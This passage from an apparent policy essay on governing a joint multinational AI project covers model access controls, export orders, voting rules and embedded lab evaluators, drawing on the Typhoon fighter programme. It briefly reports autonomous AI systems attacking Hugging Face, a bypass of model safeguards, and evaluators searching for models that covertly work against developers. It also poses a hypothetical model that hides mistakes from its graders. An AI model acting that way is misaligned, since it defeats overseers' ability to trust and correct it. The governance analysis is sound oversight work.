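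The restriction failed almost at once. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of outsiders had gained access to the model, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed its online location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data. *Closing the AI Security Gap* dates the breach to launch day, and the group reportedly still had access two weeks later. But the outsiders could only use the model, so Anthropic could cut them off once it found them, which would have been impossible if they had copied the weights.

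Governments also had a say in who joined. The White House opposed a plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. In June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. By then the earlier partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The new organisations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October the company moved to three tiers of access, which security professionals could apply for.

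This resembles an export licence because each customer needs approval and must meet conditions. The main difference is that a private company chose the customers. In the four-state project, the contract should give that decision to the agency, which would also have to check the customers' contractors.

### When the home state withdraws consent

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a more advanced model: Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. Three days later, after Amazon researchers found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June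 and lifted the controls four days later, after Anthropic made security commitments.

The legal basis was probably a 2018 export law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, and the department has often used it to control sales of chips to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) points out that the order extended technology-transfer rules to the mere use of a model. Nobody knows whether the courts would accept this.

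Withdrawing consent therefore takes effect much faster for an online model than for an aircraft. Iran could fly its F-14s for decades without American help, but foreign users of Fable 5 lost access on the day of the order. This speed is an advantage for the state that hosts the model, but it gives partners a reason to distrust the arrangement. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign governments might decide not to build on American AI at all.

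*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. In a joint project, a similar order would lock out researchers from the partner states. The treaty should therefore prohibit any host country from cutting off the others unilaterally. A second site outside the host country would help enforce that rule.

The case also illustrates how little restricting one model can achieve. When Anthropic tested the technique from the Amazon report, it found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of earlier models in the series. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check the result.

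### If open models follow within months

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. If such a model matches the joint project's model, the states' controls no longer keep that capability from anyone. This could happen quickly. Amodei wrote in November that American labs' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and in June Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos Preview within a similar period, possibly without safeguards.

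The value of the controls would then depend on how the states use the time they gain. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 critical flaws in widely used software, and defenders fix 100 a month (invented figures). Attackers would find 200 flaws left if an equally capable open model appeared after eight months, but 800 if a thief took the weights after two. Doubling the rate of repair would reduce the 800 to 600, so the states should pay for repairs as well as for secrecy. Anthropic likewise found that the main difficulty had moved from finding flaws to checking and fixing them.

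There are two reasons to pay for level 5 security even to protect a lead of less than a year. The first is that a stolen model could help its new owner develop a better one. In its 2025 standard, Anthropic expected to need protection against state hackers, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically. The second is that a hostile state may never publish its best model. Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military. Strong security would at least prevent the project from supplying that model.

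Better controls may also lengthen the lead that secrecy gives, because theft and training models to imitate another model's answers both help rivals catch up. Nobody has measured how much time better controls would add, and rivals that make the same discoveries independently would catch up anyway.

### Consent to release

Export consent can survive in an AI contract, but its force depends on what the states release.

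| What the states approve | Can they take it back? |
|---|---|
| Use through an online service | Yes, at once, as long as nobody has copied the weights |
| A copy in a customer's data centre | Only if the hardware reliably enforces their decision |
| Publication of the weights | No |

The contract should require separate consent for each of these. Approval for a hospital to use the model online should not allow it to install a copy, and approval to install a copy should not allow anyone to publish it. The agency can test online access with a few customers and expand it if nothing goes wrong, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it cannot test publication this way.

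States can also use access as a reward. MacAskill would offer cheap, restricted access and a share of the profits to non-members that stop training frontier models and do not attack members. The offer loses its appeal once they can download an equally good model. The agency should therefore review each restriction whenever a comparable open model appears, because the restriction then mainly burdens the customers who obey it.

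## Supervising the work and changing course

Consent to release comes late in a project, but the agency has to check what the labs are doing throughout the three years and decide what to do when a training run goes wrong or a lab stops cooperating.

### How NETMA supervises the Typhoon

NETMA checks that the main contractors keep their promises, and it also audits their suppliers. According to Matthews and Al-Saadi, all equipment the customer pays for on delivery carries a certificate of conformance to its specification. Suppliers of expensive items who are paid in advance also need certification. A Joint Steering Committee, with a senior representative from each nation, sits above the auditors and must make its decisions unanimously.

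The National Audit Office found that the nations often struggled to make decisions within the suggested limit of 40 working days. Some important upgrades took up to seven years to agree and deliver. Two ground-attack upgrades allow a rough comparison between acting alone and acting together. The UK upgraded its early aircraft alone between June 2004 and July 2008. The four nations first asked for a similar upgrade to the second batch in April 2005 and expected delivery from June 2012. Industry needed a year to produce an acceptable proposal, and all four nations had to agree on the use of test aircraft.

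The joint upgrade took seven years and the national one took four, but the joint upgrade was also much larger, costing £445 million against £119 million. Since even the national upgrade needed four years, much of the joint upgrade's time went on engineering rather than on reaching agreement.

The firms had a similar problem and held 796 meetings in a single year. According to Matthews and Al-Saadi, up to 60 people from four layers of national management attended. Different meetings covered the same topics, and junior meetings often could not reach a decision and had to pass it up.

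The partners also wanted different things from the aircraft. The UK needed the ground-attack role sooner than the others did. In 2008–09 the Royal Air Force flew its Typhoons for 10,000 hours, while each of the other air forces flew fewer than 4,000, and a state that flies less has less reason to hurry an upgrade. NETMA could not settle such differences because the nations had delegated so little authority to it.

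Some of this problem would have remained even without the partners. Inside the British ministry, the official responsible for the Typhoon could influence the budget holders but could not give them orders. The auditors recommended giving more power to the people in charge of delivery, and an AI agency could do this from the start.

### Eight weeks in AI

Forty working days is eight weeks. In autumn 2026 Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, by Artificial Analysis's count. If an agency took eight weeks to choose a model to build on, its choice could be out of date before the vote. The delays also add up when each decision depends on the one before, so ten such decisions would use 80 of the 156 weeks in the invented contract.

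Slow decisions can help if the main danger is moving too fast. In his proposal for Forethought, MacAskill writes that the ability to pause for even a few months could be "hugely valuable". A committee that takes eight weeks to approve a larger training run gives testers eight more weeks to work. But MacAskill also lists bureaucracy among the drawbacks of an international project, because it could let competitors catch up or lead to incompetent decisions. The delay is useful only if testers use the time and rivals don't overtake the project in the meantime.

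Delay by the states' committee is cautious if a training run cannot start without their approval, but it lets a dangerous model go on training if the run continues until they agree to stop it. The Typhoon's partners rarely faced this second problem because an aircraft, unlike a model in training, does not change while it waits for an upgrade.

The number of states needed to stop a run therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that each of the four states in the example judges the evidence separately, and has a 70% chance of wanting to stop a dangerous run and a 10% chance of wanting to stop a safe one. The figures are invented.

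| States needed to stop the run | Chance of stopping a dangerous run | Chance of stopping a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 34% |
| Two | 92% | 5% |
| Three | 65% | 0.4% |
| All four | 24% | 0.01% |

Under the Typhoon's unanimity rule, the states would stop a dangerous run only about a quarter of the time. Letting any single state stop a run would interrupt a third of the safe ones. Requiring two states to agree is a reasonable compromise on these figures. In practice, the states would read the same reports and tend to make the same mistakes, so the differences between the rules would be smaller.

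### MacAskill's voting rule

MacAskill replaces consensus with votes weighted by equity. The United States would hold 52%, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. The eight other founding members, including Japan and Germany, would share 15%, a little under 2% each on average. Another 10% is reserved for countries in good standing, and 23% is for sale to later members. MacAskill's wording could also mean 15% for each of the eight, but the shares would then total more than 100%.

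The summary of the proposal and the draft treaty in its appendix set different voting rules for major decisions. The summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes.

The United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. The other eight founders have 15 points between them, so their votes would be enough only if all eight agreed. Under the draft treaty, the United States could also get the points from countries that joined later, and so outvote every other founder. Under the summary's rule, it would still have to persuade five of the other founders.

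The draft treaty may give the other founders even less protection at the start. Votes are proportional to equity, but companies that buy equity get no votes, and the treaty does not specify how to count equity that nobody has bought yet. If the nine founders were the only voters, the United States would have 78% of the votes (52/67) and could make major decisions alone. Negotiators who wanted a check on the United States would need to keep the condition about founding members or fix the American share at 52% of all votes.

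The Forethought draft treats these decisions as major:

- which lab develops the AI
- limits on the "model spec", the document that sets out how the AI should behave
- when to deploy a model
- whether to pass intellectual property to companies
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to turn away a country or company that is willing to join
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- changes to the treaty
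- enforcement of the organisation's agreements

The project's scaling policy, which would govern how development proceeds, also needs two-thirds of the votes. Starting or pausing a particular training run is not on the list of decisions that need two-thirds, so the United States could apparently decide that alone within the policy. Ending a lab's contract is not on the list either, so the United States could dismiss a lab by simple majority and then lack the votes to hire another.

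Equity weighting would work differently in the invented project, where the states' payments, from $24 billion down to $6 billion, would give them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the votes. No state would have a majority, but the largest contributor could block any decision that needs two-thirds of the votes, because the other three would hold only 60%. The two largest contributors would hold 70%, enough to pass such a decision. If the rule also required the support of three of the four states, those two would need one more partner, and any two states could block a decision.

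### Outside assessors in the labs

An inspector in an aircraft plant can check a part against its drawing, but there is no equivalent specification for a safe AI model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that labs don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Nor is there a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

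Inspecting the finished model would also be too late for some dangers. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while the lab is still using it internally, and the risk depends partly on how well the lab monitors it. A certificate of conformance for a model would not cover any of these problems, so inspectors need to be in the lab during training.

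Two labs began to allow this in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, were getting access similar to an employee's. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
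- METR will search for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. To Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, this looks a lot like contract work.

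The terms for METR at Anthropic come from *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company. Mowshowitz quotes most of the terms for Apollo at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May see | Roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
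| May ask | Employees, whom Anthropic encourages to talk as they would to colleagues | Pre-approved employees, and others once OpenAI is involved |
| May publish | Its own assessments, with no company veto | Two reports, but nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| The lab may remove | Material in narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model design | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
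| May reveal that something is missing | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said that only two of the four organisations really seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

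METR published its first results from inside Anthropic on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and took no payment.

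METR also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An assessor without internal data would have struggled to make that judgement.

Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this work, whereas the policy it announced in October allowed removals only in narrow categories. The difference may be because METR began the work in August, before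 that announcement.

By contrast, Anthropic removed nothing from an earlier METR review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), although the terms let it veto publication altogether. That review was based on only one internal report. Deeper access gives an assessor better evidence, but it also exposes more material that the lab may want to keep out of the published review.

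A programme agency could avoid part of this conflict because it needs to see the evidence but not publish it. Its assessors could read lab A's secrets in confidence and report their conclusions to the member states, though the public would still have to trust the assessors.

The existing assessors also depend on the labs' permission. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, its people have social ties to lab employees, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The agency's contract would remove the last weakness for the project's own runs, since the agency would pay only if assessors had access. If lab B locked them out, it would lose about $560 million a month. Labs of this size can survive such a loss, so the agency would also need the right to halt the run.

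An assessor who works in several labs could carry secrets between them. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The agency should send a separate team to each lab and let only a few people compare the findings.

### Replacing a lab halfway through

Threatening to dismiss a lab is useful only if the agency can finish the work without it. The Typhoon's partners could hardly replace one another, because each had the factories and design knowledge for its own part of the aircraft. France and Germany gave up the FCAS fighter when their companies could not agree on who should control it.

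Under the Forethought draft, the project owns its models, which would help if a lab left. But the draft has no rules for the handover, and a half-trained model is hard to use without the lab that trained it. The agency would have a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. To continue the same run, a new lab would also need the training software, the data and the software's record of its recent adjustments to the weights. It would probably also need to talk to the people who had dealt with earlier problems. Much of this is the old lab's background knowledge, which it will not want a rival to see.

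The contract should therefore settle each item before the work begins.

| | The departing lab keeps | The agency gets |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Its employees, though it may not stop them from joining the successor | Three months of paid help from the main engineers |
| Computing sites | Sites it had before the project | The right to take over leases and chips that the project pays for |
| Half-trained model | Any base model it trained at its own expense | Every checkpoint, with the right to run, test and retrain it |
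| Training software | Ownership and secrecy | A sealed copy that an independent body may use to repair the model |

The last two rows can conflict if the project's model started from lab B's base model. In that case the agency needs a permanent licence to use the base model inside the joint one. From the first day, the agency should also store the checkpoints on machines it controls, under whatever joint control of the weights the states have chosen, because nobody can prove later that a departing lab has deleted its copies.

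Continuing another lab's run can be worth a try even if it will probably fail. Suppose lab B leaves halfway through an $8 billion run. Lab C could start again for $8 billion, or first spend $1 billion trying to take over the checkpoint. If that works, lab C needs only the remaining $4 billion. If it doesn't, lab C has to start again (invented figures). With a probability of success p, the expected cost in billions of dollars is

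1 + 4p + 8(1 − p) = 9 − 4p.

This is less than $8 billion if p is above 25%. At 50%, the agency would save $1 billion on average, although it would also lose time if the attempt failed.

Parallel runs make it much easier to replace a lab. Lab A or C already has its own model in training, so the agency can move lab B's money and computing there without moving lab B's methods. The agency loses this option in the third stage, when only one lab is left. It could pay the runner-up to keep a team and its last checkpoint ready for the first few months of that stage, when the agency is most likely to discover that it chose the wrong winner.

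When a lab leaves, who pays should depend on the reason. A lab that reports a serious fault in its own model should recover its allowed costs, or it will be tempted to hide the fault. A lab that walks out or breaks the security rules should pay for the handover. If the states simply change their minds, they should pay a cancellation fee.

### Dividing the powers

The invented project could have a director who runs the agency and a board with one representative from each of the four states, while the governments make a few irreversible decisions. This draft also sets deadlines for most decisions and specifies what happens if a deadline is missed.

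| Decision | Who decides | Deadline | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for finished work, or moving up to $500 million between labs | Director | 5 working days | The existing budget stands |
| Pausing a project training run | Director, or any two states | None | The run continues |
| Restarting a paused run | Board | 10 working days | The run stays paused |
| Funding the next stage | Board | 20 working days | No new money |
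| Offering the model to customers online | Board | 20 working days | The model stays inside the project |
| Dismissing a lab | Board, without the lab's home state | 20 working days | The lab stays but may not begin a new run |
| Releasing the weights, admitting a state or changing the treaty | All four governments | None | Nothing changes |

Board decisions other than dismissals need two-thirds of the votes and the support of three of the four states. Labs A and B are both in the first state, which holds 40% of the votes and could block their dismissal under that rule. A dismissal therefore needs the support of two of the other three states instead.

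Unlike the British official in charge of the Typhoon, the director controls the project's money and can act on a warning the same day. But the director cannot restart a run, so a single person can make the project more cautious but not less. Each state may bring two people to a board meeting, which keeps attendance far below the 60 people who sometimes came to the Typhoon's meetings.

Suppose assessors at lab B find that the lab's model has been hiding mistakes from its graders. The director pauses the run that afternoon, and the board has two weeks to decide whether the repair is good enough to continue. If the idle chips cost $20 million a day (an invented figure), the full two weeks would cost $280 million. The agency should pay this, so that lab B has no reason to argue with the assessors over money. If the decision took the 40 working days suggested for the Typhoon, the pause would cost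 $1.12 billion.
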